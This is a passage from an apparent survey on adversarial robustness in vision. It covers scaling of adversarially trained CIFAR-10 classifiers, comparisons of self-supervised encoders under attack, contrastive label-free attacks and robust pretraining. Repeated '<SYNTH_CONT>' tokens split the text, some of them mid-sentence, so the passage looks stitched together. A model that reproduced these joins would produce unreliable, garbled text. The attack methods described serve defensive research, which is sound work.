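According to the formula, the previous record holder, a 2023 network with 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy, was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The largest network in the study, a WideResNet-94-16, set the record. It trained on 500 million samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones, and the generated images came from a pool of 300 million distinct images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, where the best ordinary classifiers reach almost 100%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this network first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and according to *VanillaBench*, the table's newest entries date from 2024.

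The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% on the same test, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. Bartoldson and colleagues expect much slower progress from now on. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. The record network took more than $10^{21}$ operations. Extending a curve over nine orders of magnitude is risky, and a better training method could change the curve altogether. But scaling up the same method clearly takes a great deal of computation to gain a few more points.

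ImageNet is harder, and tests usually allow a perturbation budget of only 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested only one ImageNet network at that budget. It had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. This early baseline is a poor guide to what newer networks can do.

Small differences between published scores can come from how the networks are tested. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out the FAB attack, and its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench for the same networks.

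### What a norm-bounded score leaves untested

A score under AutoAttack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. Only a mathematical proof can provide a lower limit. One MNIST network tested by Croce and Hein kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so no future attack within the same budget can lower the score by more than 0.64 points. On CIFAR-10 with large budgets, networks with such proofs were much less robust in 2020 than adversarially trained networks appeared to be, so the leading figures there are upper limits measured with known attacks.

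The score also applies only to one norm and one budget. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness under other distance measures. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that. A rotated picture, a printed patch or a change of lighting usually falls outside the budget, so the network with the highest score can still fail on any of these.

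Some altered images within the budget are unfair tests because they no longer show their labelled class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify them. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

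If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.5%, close to the level at which the formula predicts networks will stop improving. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human figure to 96.5%. The panel was small and not quite independent, since it consisted of three people from the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. Still, the result suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is impossible, and that part of the remaining error comes from assuming that a small perturbation never changes what a picture shows.

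## Is self-supervised pretraining robust without adversarial examples?

Self-supervised pretraining without adversarial examples gives an encoder almost no protection against attack, even though the encoder never learns class boundaries from labels. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SimCLR, as a baseline for their robust pretraining method, RoCL, and added a linear layer. The resulting classifier was correct on 91.25% of clean test images, but only 0.63% under PGD at 8/255. An ordinary supervised network fell from 92.82% to 0.00%. SimCLR's lead under attack amounts to 63 of the 10,000 test images, and both scores under attack are far below the 10% expected from guessing.

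Networks keep more accuracy under weaker attacks, but whether SimCLR or supervised training does better depends on the attack and the network. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the supervised ResNet-18 kept 13.0% accuracy and the SimCLR one kept 2.1%. Under an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, the supervised network kept 15.6% and SimCLR 25.8% at a budget of 12. With a ResNet-50, SimCLR was more accurate under both norms. Ilyas and colleagues measured 0.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same L2 budget, so the L2 attacks here may have been too weak for a gap of a few points to be informative.

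### Eight models on ImageNet

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) made the largest comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, testing seven self-supervised models and one supervised model, all ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained only to give two views of an image the same representation could succeed by giving every image the same representation. The seven self-supervised methods prevent this in different ways. SimCLR and MoCoV3 push the representations of different images apart. BYOL and DINO train one network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. SwAV sorts images into clusters of about equal size, and Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage the entries of a representation from duplicating one another.

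Each model was tested under 34 attack settings. In 18, the attack computed a new perturbation for every image, and in the other 16 it used one universal perturbation for all images. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The relative drop is the average share of clean accuracy that a model loses over the 34 settings.

| Model | Clean | Per-image attacks, average | Universal perturbations, average | All 34, average | Relative drop | PGD alone, 40 steps, larger budget |
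|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 40.5 | 46 | 0.8 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 38.9 | 48 | 0.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 37.0 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 49 | 1.2 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 55 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 34.2 | 55 | 0.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 57 | 0.1 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 53 | 0.2 |

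Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one on ImageNet. On average, four scored higher than the supervised model and three scored lower. Under per-image attacks, the four led by 1.5 to 2.7 points, while the other three trailed by 3.5 to 4.8. These results don't support the paper's statement that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust. The abstract's "generally" is closer, though only four of the seven models fit it. Self-supervised models compare better on relative drops, partly because that measure favours models with low clean accuracy. SimCLR, for example, has the lowest average under attack but a smaller relative drop than the supervised model.

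### What an average over attacks measures

The 40.5% average overstates robustness because it combines attacks that hardly work with attacks that leave almost no accuracy, as the detailed results in Çağatan and colleagues' supplement show. Changing a single pixel left the eight models with 66% to 73% accuracy, close to their clean scores. PGD at the larger of its two L-infinity budgets left between 0.1% and 1.2% after 40 steps. A model with 0% accuracy under PGD and 70% under the one-pixel attack would average 35%, and adding more weak attacks would raise that average. Robust accuracy usually depends on the strongest attack on each image, as it does with AutoAttack.

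The supplement lists the PGD budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit, but the unit is almost certainly 1/255. The FGSM results for BYOL closely match those in an earlier paper that gives the unit, *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022). BYOL's accuracy in that paper was 39.40% at 0.25/255 and 13.50% at 1/255, compared with 39.41% and 13.47% in the newer study. The larger PGD budget would therefore be a single brightness step, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, and it was enough to bring every model's accuracy close to zero.

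At the smaller budget, the PGD attack seems to have been badly set up. FGSM left SimCLR with 24.3% accuracy, while PGD left it with 26.6% after 20 steps and 26.8% after 40. A multi-step attack doing less damage than a single-step one is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Gupta and colleagues reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 10.9% with PGD at the same budget, and to 4.4% with AutoAttack. Perhaps the step size was too large for such a small budget. Whatever the cause, the averages in the table overstate the models' robustness.

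### Three versions of MoCo

SimCLR and MoCoV3 both use the InfoNCE loss but are at opposite ends of the table. To find out why, Çağatan and colleagues compared three versions of MoCo. The first uses a queue of representations from earlier batches as negatives and computes them with a momentum encoder, a second network whose weights slowly follow those of the main encoder. The second version adds stronger augmentation and a projection head with several layers. The third drops the queue, uses larger batches and adds a prediction head, a small network that predicts one view's representation from the other's.

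The relative drop over all attacks was 71% for the first version, 52% for the second and 46% for the third. Clean accuracy also rose, from 60.6% to 67.7% to 74.6%. The second version improved almost entirely against universal perturbations, where the drop fell from 77% to 39%, while the drop against per-image attacks fell only from 66% to 64%. The third version improved mainly against per-image attacks, where the drop fell to 54%.

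Çağatan and colleagues credit the projection head for the first improvement, and the prediction head and larger batches for the second. They also think the momentum encoder helps. They did not isolate any of these causes, since each new version changed several things at once. They concede that their baselines were not fully controlled because they had to rely on published models.

Some of their other results count against parts of the explanation. Under per-image attacks, the relative drop for BYOL was 57% with a batch size of 128, 56% with 512 and 56% for the standard model, so batch size probably matters little. Augmentation made a visible difference in BYOL, where the drop under universal perturbations was 46% without colour distortion and 39% with the full set, although they consider it marginal in the step from the first MoCo to the second. All three versions of MoCo have a momentum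 encoder, as does DINO, which did badly here. The prediction head remains a reasonable guess, but testing it would take two models that differ in nothing else.

Longer training did not reduce robustness. MoCoV3's average over all attacks rose from 35.7% after 100 passes through ImageNet to 40.5% after 1,000, and SwAV's rose from 28.4% after 100 passes to 32.6% after 800.

### Other datasets and other tasks

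The self-supervised models looked better when the encoder was frozen and a new linear layer was trained for each of nine other image collections. All seven had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised model's 31.2%, ranging from 32.4% for SwAV to 40.3% for MoCoV3. Six of the seven also had higher clean accuracy on these collections than the supervised model.

On CIFAR-10, the supervised model had the highest accuracy under FGSM at the smaller budget, 42.8%, but the lowest at the larger budget, 29.7%. All seven self-supervised models did better at the larger budget than at the smaller one, with SimCLR rising from 37.9% to 59.9%. PGD at the larger budget left at most 0.03% accuracy, so FGSM's single step had probably overshot. Some of the self-supervised models' lead in the averages therefore comes from FGSM failing.

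Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network narrowed the gap and changed which models were vulnerable. With linear layers, the models that lost most on ImageNet also lost most elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over all attacks. After fine-tuning, the correlation was still 0.88 for universal perturbations but only 0.12 for per-image attacks. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight models, but the contrast is large.

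Çağatan and colleagues then asked whether the weakness lies in the encoder or in the layer on top. For each model they compared how far FGSM turned the logits $l$ with how far it turned the encoder's representation $f$:

$$D = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(1 - \cos(l, l_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\mathrm{mean}\big(1 - \cos(f, f_{\text{adv}})\big)} .$$

A $D$ well above 1 means that the last layer amplifies the change in direction. $D$ and a similar ratio for the size of the change together accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between models with linear layers, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. Fitting two ratios to only eight models can easily give a high percentage by chance, and the analysis covers only FGSM, so the ratios are worth investigating but don't yet explain the accuracy loss.

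In semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the differences between the models nearly disappeared. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. On the Pascal VOC photographs, with frozen encoders, the scores fell from between 74 and 78 to between 16 and 21, a relative drop of 73% to 78%. The supervised model came last by a small margin. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the relative drop was 74% to 84%.

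Object detection showed much the same weakness, though the results were less consistent. With frozen encoders, scores for detecting people in photographs dropped by 75% to 85%, and the supervised model was in the middle at 79%. On COCO, which contains many kinds of object, the drops ranged from 50% to 67%, and the supervised model came last. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the choice of encoder matters less here because the attacks work mainly on the parts added for each task, but they did not test this separately. The segmentation averages can also hide differences between encoders because they combine attacks with very different effects, with one leaving a score below 0.1 and another leaving a score above 69.

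### Does pushing images apart make an encoder fragile?

Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that contrastive pretraining makes a network more vulnerable than supervised training does. They also proposed a mechanism. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so each representation can be treated as a point on a sphere of radius 1. SimCLR's loss for a positive pair then splits into

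$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \operatorname*{mean}_{k \neq i} \exp\!\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big) + \log(2N-1) .$$

The first term pulls the two views of an image together. The second pushes view $i$ away from the rest of the batch, and the third is a constant. Wang and Isola, in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (2020), call the two effects alignment and uniformity. Alignment places the views of one image close together, and uniformity spreads the images as a whole roughly evenly over the sphere.

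An even spread keeps a lot of information about each image, but without labels, the loss also pushes apart two different photographs of cats. Gupta and colleagues call such pairs false negatives. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, about one negative in ten is false. The cat images therefore spread out until many lie near the dog images, where a small perturbation is enough to change the predicted class. A supervised loss can let the cat images form a tight cluster with more room around it.

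To test this, they trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with three losses, using 1,000 passes and nearly the same augmentation for each, and averaged the results over five runs. The second loss in the table, the important control, is also contrastive but uses the labels to treat images of the same class as positives.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | FGSM, 8/255 (%) | PGD, L2 budget 0.25 (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
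|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| Supervised, contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 18.4 | 24.3 |
| Self-supervised, contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 8.3 | 13.7 |

The network trained without labels came last in every test, here and on CIFAR-100. Since the supervised contrastive network did better, comparing representations is not harmful in itself. Training without labels also left the classes less separate. Images of different classes were on average 1.19 times as far apart as images of the same class, compared with 1.98 times for the supervised contrastive network. Gupta and colleagues closed up to 68% of the robustness gap by gradually removing likely false negatives during training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and robustness changed with it.

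Gupta and colleagues' L1 results contradict those of Kim and colleagues. At a perturbation budget of 8, Gupta and colleagues measured 11.5% accuracy for the self-supervised ResNet-50 and 16.5% for the one trained with cross-entropy. At a budget of 7.84, Kim and colleagues measured 50.2% for SimCLR and 28.8% for the supervised network. Gupta and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy much further for both types of network, so it probably measures robustness better.

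If false negatives are the main reason self-supervised networks are less robust than supervised ones, the gap should shrink as the number of classes grows. It does shrink from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where only about one negative in a hundred is false. Under AutoAttack, the self-supervised network lost 85% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the supervised contrastive network lost 75%. On CIFAR-100, they lost 88% and 84%. The gap should be small on ImageNet, where about one negative in a thousand is false, but under PGD at 0.25/255, SimCLR kept 10.9% and a supervised ResNet-50 kept 28.2%. These two networks differ in much more than their negatives, so something else in the training may be responsible.

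Where Çağatan and colleagues tested the same models as Gupta and colleagues, the results largely agree, although Çağatan and colleagues say that their findings contradict the earlier study. Both groups found BYOL somewhat more robust than the supervised ResNet-50 under PGD at 0.25/255, and SwAV and SimCLR clearly less robust. They disagree over MoCoV3 and DINO. Gupta and colleagues tested these two only as vision transformers and found DINO, which uses no negatives, more robust. Çağatan and colleagues found the same order for transformers, with relative drops of 42% for DINO and 51% for MoCoV3, but the reverse for ResNet-50, with drops of 55% for DINO and 46% for MoCoV3.

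MoCoV3 as a ResNet-50 is a counterexample, because it pushes images apart and still withstood the attacks better than the supervised network. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10, and found no meaningful relation to robustness across their models. The even spread therefore seems to matter when everything else is equal, as in the controlled CIFAR experiment, but network design and the rest of the training recipe can outweigh it. Unfortunately, Çağatan and colleagues did not include a supervised transformer in their comparison. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a supervised transformer kept 27.5% under PGD at 1/255, while DINO kept 14.1% and MoCoV3 2.4%.

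### DINO, DINOv2 and masked autoencoders

Larger and more recent encoders are also vulnerable. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, tested vision transformers trained with DINO and with its larger-scale successor, DINOv2. With a linear layer added, the DINOv2 encoders correctly classified 94% to 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 98% to 99% of clean STL-10 images. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, every standard encoder had an accuracy of 0.00 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

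Attacks also reduced performance on the other tasks. On Pascal VOC, the segmentation score of DINOv2 fell from 0.83 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In depth estimation, the typical error of the larger DINOv2 encoder rose from 0.46 to 2.74, and that of DINO rose from 0.61 to 1.79, so DINOv2 was better than DINO on clean images but worse under attack. Çağatan and colleagues also tested DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder (trained by masked image modelling), and found that neither was consistently stronger or weaker than their other models.

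Kowalczuk and colleagues used a second attack that needs no labels and pushes an image's representation as far as possible from the original. Against ordinary encoders it was almost as destructive as PGD, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 1% and 4%. They then fine-tuned DINO on perturbed ImageNet images with a method called DeACL, which keeps the representations of clean and perturbed images close together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 73% under the label-free attack but was still only 2% under PGD, which targets the classifier's answer, so resistance to the first attack did not carry over to the second. On STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 23%. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the low CIFAR-10 accuracy to the mismatch between the fine-tuning and test images. The perturbation budget may also have contributed, since they fine-tuned at 4/255 and attacked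 at 8/255.

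## How can an image be attacked when it has no label?

An attack needs a loss that rises as the network gets closer to an error, but an unlabelled image has no class for the network to get wrong. *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2020) solves this by treating every image in a batch as its own class. The contrastive loss then becomes an ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the attacks from supervised learning work on it with few changes.

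### From cross-entropy to the contrastive loss

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. Its score for that class is $w_k \cdot f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector that the rest of the network computes from the image. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the cross-entropy loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$L_{\text{ce}} = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot f(x))}{\sum_k \exp(w_k \cdot f(x))} .$$

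Now take a batch of $B$ unlabelled images and make two random views of each, $x_i^p$ and $x_i^q$. Ho and Vasconcelos write the contrastive loss for $x_i^q$ as

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(f(x_i^p) \cdot f(x_i^q)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} \exp\big(f(x_k^p) \cdot f(x_i^q)/\tau\big)} .$$

Setting $w_k = f(x_k^p)/\tau$ turns this into the first formula, with $x_i^q$ as the input and $i$ as its label. The label requires no annotation, because it is only the image's position in the batch. SimCLR's loss compares each view with both views of every other image, so it has two weight vectors for each of those images, but the same substitution works.

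Here, each new batch of images brings a new set of classes and weights, whereas an ordinary classifier's weights change slowly during training and represent the same classes throughout.

### The instance-wise attack

Kim and colleagues put the contrastive loss into the PGD update. If $v$ is one view of an image, $v'$ is the other view and $N$ is the set of views of other images, each step is

$$v^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(v^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{v^t} L_{\text{con}}(v^t, v', N)\big)\Big) .$$

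The projection $\Pi$ keeps the result within $\epsilon$ of the starting view, as in supervised PGD. Kim and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.0314 (about 8/255) and used seven steps of 0.007 and a temperature of 0.5. The perturbation makes the view look less like its partner and more like views of other images.

Suppose the view has only three candidate matches in the batch. The table gives the view's cosine similarity to each candidate and the resulting softmax probability at a temperature of 0.5.

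| Candidate | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other view of the same image | 0.9 | 69% | 0.4 | 32% |
| View of a second image | 0.1 | 14% | 0.6 | 47% |
| View of a third image | 0.2 | 17% | 0.2 | 21% |

Before the attack, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.9/0.5}}{e^{0.9/0.5} + e^{0.1/0.5} + e^{0.2/0.5}} = -\log \frac{6.05}{8.76} \approx 0.37 .$$

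Afterwards it is

$$-\log \frac{e^{0.4/0.5}}{e^{0.4/0.5} + e^{0.6/0.5} + e^{0.2/0.5}} = -\log \frac{2.23}{7.04} \approx 1.15 .$$

The best match is now the second image, so the attack has succeeded without anyone knowing what either picture shows.

The attack's effect on the negatives matters, because if it had only lowered the similarity to the true partner from 0.9 to 0.4, the loss would be 0.80 and the partner would still be the best match. The gradient gives the rate at which each change in similarity raises the loss. This rate is $(1-p)/\tau$ for lowering the similarity to the partner, where $p$ is the partner's probability, and $p_k/\tau$ for raising the similarity to a negative with probability $p_k$. At the start of the example, the rates are 0.62 for the partner, 0.28 for the second image and 0.34 for the third. By the end, the second image's rate has risen to 0.94, because the gradient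 towards a wrong image grows as the attacked image becomes more similar to it.

The budget limits changes to the cropped and recoloured view rather than to the original photograph. Kim and colleagues chose this because different random views lead to different perturbations, which gives the encoder more variety to train on. After training, however, an attacker will usually alter the whole photograph. The survey *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022) describes AdvCL, which perturbs the original image for this reason. AdvCL compares the perturbed image with two clean views and a copy that keeps only the fine detail.

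Kim and colleagues also tried measuring the attack against the original image instead of the second random view. Pretraining this way gave higher clean accuracy (88.0% compared with 83.7%) and lower robust accuracy at 8/255 (36.6% compared with 40.3%). They take this as a sign that the choice hardly matters, which seems to understate a difference of about four points in each direction.

### Which views to perturb

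A pair of views gives the attacker several options, and three papers from 2020 chose differently.

| Method | What the attack changes | What stays clean | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One view of each image | The other view | 7 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Both views of each image | Neither view | 5 |
| Ho and Vasconcelos | A copy of one view, used as a weight vector | The view itself, used as the input | 1 |

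Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, look for the two perturbations together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\; \|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{con}}(v+\delta,\; v'+\delta') .$$

Perturbing both views can drive them much further apart. In the example, the attack lowered the similarity from 0.9 to 0.4 by turning one vector about 40 degrees, which widened the angle between the two vectors from about 26 degrees to about 66. If the other view's vector can turn equally far in the opposite direction, the angle grows to 107 degrees and the similarity drops to −0.29. Such pairs may be too hard to learn from. Jiang and colleagues got better encoders by perturbing only one view, or by adding clean pairs alongside the perturbed ones, than by training on doubly perturbed pairs alone.

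Ho and Vasconcelos leave the classifier's input alone and perturb its weights. They take one view of each image, $x_k^q$, and use a perturbed copy of it as the weight vector for image $k$. The attack then maximises the loss of the whole batch:

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B} \; \sum_{i=1}^{B} L_{\text{ce}}\big(x_i^q,\, i;\; w_k = f(x_k^q + \delta_k)/\tau\big) .$$

In an attack on the input, $\delta_i$ affects one term of such a sum. In this attack, $\delta_k$ affects all $B$ terms, because every view in the batch is compared with $w_k$. Differentiating the sum with respect to $w_k$ gives the direction that raises the loss fastest:

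$$\sum_{i \neq k} P(k \mid x_i)\, f(x_i) \;-\; \big(1 - P(k \mid x_k)\big)\, f(x_k) ,$$

where $P(k \mid x_i)$ is the probability of matching view $i$ to image $k$. The attack moves $w_k$ away from its own image and towards all the others, most of all towards those that already resemble it. This makes positive pairs less alike and negative pairs more alike in one operation.

Ho and Vasconcelos use FGSM, which computes the gradient once, at the clean view. At that point the perturbed copy and the original are identical, so their cosine similarity is at its maximum and has a gradient of zero. With a loss based on cosine similarity, such as SimCLR's, only the other images in the batch therefore determine the direction of the step. An attack with more steps or a random start would also use the image's own view.

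Inputs and weights are less distinct in SimCLR's full loss, because each view takes both roles in turn. When Jiang and colleagues maximise that loss over a batch, the perturbed views also serve as one another's negatives.

### Which loss to raise

Kim and colleagues compared the contrastive loss with three simpler losses that only measure how far the perturbed view has moved from its target. Two of these are mean squared error, which averages the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors, and Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences. For each loss, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, added a linear layer and tested the resulting classifier against ordinary PGD, which uses labels.

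| Loss raised by the attack in pretraining | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | PGD, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 |
| Mean squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 7.88 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 1.65 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the contrastive loss is the most effective. It clearly beats two of the other three losses. At the usual budget, though, it beats mean squared error by 15 test images out of 10,000, and mean squared error has 4.6 points more clean accuracy.

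The gap between mean squared error and cosine similarity is puzzling. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u - v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v) ,$$

so raising one is the same as lowering the other, and PGD would take identical steps because it uses only the sign of the gradient. A difference of 31 points can't come from the choice between these two measures alone. Most likely the squared error was taken on vectors of unequal length, which lets the attack stretch or shrink a vector as well as turn it. If so, the table says as much about how to scale the vectors as about which loss to use.

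The negatives might matter more when the pretraining method itself has none, as with BYOL. The obvious attack then makes the two views as dissimilar as possible, without directing the perturbed view towards any other image. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* that the perturbed view ends up at a more or less random place among the representations, where the encoder learns little from it. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, two contrastive methods had 39.4% and 42.9% accuracy under PGD, while two methods that use only positive pairs had 16.2% and 32.3%.

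Those methods differ in both their training loss and their attack, so we can't tell from comparing them which one is responsible. In a second experiment, Kim, Ha and colleagues changed only the attack. They pushed a view towards another image picked at random from the batch, instead of away from its partner, again without labels. On a dataset they call CIFAR-5, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.3% to 31.6% with BYOL, and from 36.5% to 47.6% with SimSiam, a similar method without BYOL's slowly changing copy of the network. Clean accuracy also rose, by 8 and 11 points respectively. Pushing a view towards a target image therefore seems to help, even when the target is chosen at random.

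Another argument for the contrastive attack is a proof that, in a simplified linear model, an attack using only the positive pair produces smaller perturbations. This argument is less convincing, because in a linear model any attack that moves a representation as far as possible will use its whole perturbation budget. If the contrastive attack has an advantage, it must lie in the direction of the perturbation rather than its size.

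### Perturbing vectors instead of pixels

Like supervised adversarial training, all these attacks add computation, because each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the encoder. Qi and Shah suggest that this extra computation is why most pixel-level methods had been tested only on small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

A cheaper approach changes the representations directly. Implicit feature modification, one of the methods in the survey, takes the vector $z$ of a view and shifts its positive and negatives by a fixed amount:

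$$z_{\text{pos}} \leftarrow z_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon z, \qquad z_{\text{neg}} \leftarrow z_{\text{neg}} + \epsilon z .$$

If $z$ has length 1, this lowers the positive similarity by $\epsilon$ and raises every negative similarity by the same amount. In the three-candidate example, $\epsilon = 0.1$ changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.51. Another method, AdCo, keeps a store of negative vectors and moves each one towards the views it already resembles.

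Neither method produces an altered image, and perhaps no image within the budget would have the shifted vector. Training on these vectors makes the matching task harder but doesn't prepare the encoder for changed pixels. Qi and Shah therefore describe AdCo as a way to improve accuracy on later tasks, not robustness.

### How much a label-free attack harms a classifier

A perturbation that makes an encoder confuse two images doesn't necessarily make a classifier choose the wrong class. Ho and Vasconcelos tested this by feeding their perturbed images to a classifier trained on the encoder's representations. The perturbations raised both the contrastive loss and the classifier's cross-entropy loss more than random noise of the same size did. But they cut the classifier's accuracy by only about 20%, far less than supervised attacks usually do.

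Ho and Vasconcelos attribute this to the changing weights. A supervised attack targets fixed class boundaries, whereas theirs targets whichever images share the batch, so the best direction for one batch may be a poor one for the next. One could test this directly by averaging the gradient over several batches, which should strengthen the attack if they are right.

Another possible reason is that the nearest wrong image is a false negative, such as a second cat. Moving towards it would raise the contrastive loss without changing the class. FGSM also takes only one step, which may contribute. The lack of a label can't be the whole explanation, because Kowalczuk and colleagues' label-free attack left ordinary encoders with almost no accuracy.

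Kim and colleagues report a much stronger effect on other networks. They made instance-wise examples on their own pretrained encoder and tested them on an adversarially trained supervised network. Its accuracy was 47.3%, close to the 44.5% it had under direct attack and well below the 69.8% it had on examples made with labels on the same encoder. However, accuracy was still 47.4% when the budget was doubled to 16/255, which is suspect because a larger budget should make the attack stronger. If the examples started from cropped and recoloured views, as they do in pretraining, those changes may have caused much of the damage.

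The evidence that the two kinds of error are related is stronger when the attack targets the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) found that such attacks raised the contrastive loss of images. The paper's defence searches for a second perturbation that lowers the loss again and adds that perturbation to the image, which requires no label at test time.

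## How is an encoder trained to be robust without labels?

Robust pretraining uses the same loop as supervised adversarial training, but computes the loss on a task that needs no labels. Researchers still use labels later to train a classifier on the representations, so the robustness they report depends on how many labels they used and at which stage. Most of them tested on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

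### Rotations, jigsaws and missing patches

The earliest of these experiments used every label. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a second output layer to a classifier during adversarial training. This layer receives the image turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and has to identify the angle. Texture may be enough to recognise a zebra, but it doesn't show whether the zebra is upside down, so they expected the task to make the network attend to shape. For a perturbed image $x'$ with label $y$, the loss is

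$$L(\theta, x', y) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r} -\log q_r\big(R_r(x')\big) ,$$

where $R_r$ turns the image by the angle $r$ and $q_r$ is the probability that the second layer gives to that angle.

Adding the rotation task raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. During training, the attack increased both parts of the loss, but attacking only the classification part worked about as well. The benefit therefore came from learning to predict rotations. When the task was added to TRADES, the gain was only 1.2 points. Some of the 5.6-point gain may come from protection against robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described a year later. Their plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 56.8%, 12 points above the 44.8% baseline, although the two groups used different networks and slightly different attacks.

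Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, moved the self-supervised task into a separate pretraining stage. They tried rotation prediction, Jigsaw and Selfie. In Jigsaw, the network predicts how the pieces of an image were shuffled, and in Selfie, it picks the right patch to fill a gap. They pretrained part of a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 training images without labels, using either ordinary or adversarial training. Then they trained the whole network adversarially with all the labels.

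| Pretraining without labels | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | Passes of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72 | 47.22 | 99 |
| Selfie, ordinary | 85.56 | 50.42 | 60 |
| Selfie, adversarial | 86.02 | 51.05 | 50 |
| Rotation, ordinary | 86.66 | 50.95 | 45 |
| Rotation, adversarial | 85.66 | 50.40 | 46 |
| Jigsaw, ordinary | 85.18 | 50.94 | 46 |
| Jigsaw, adversarial | 84.50 | 49.61 | 48 |

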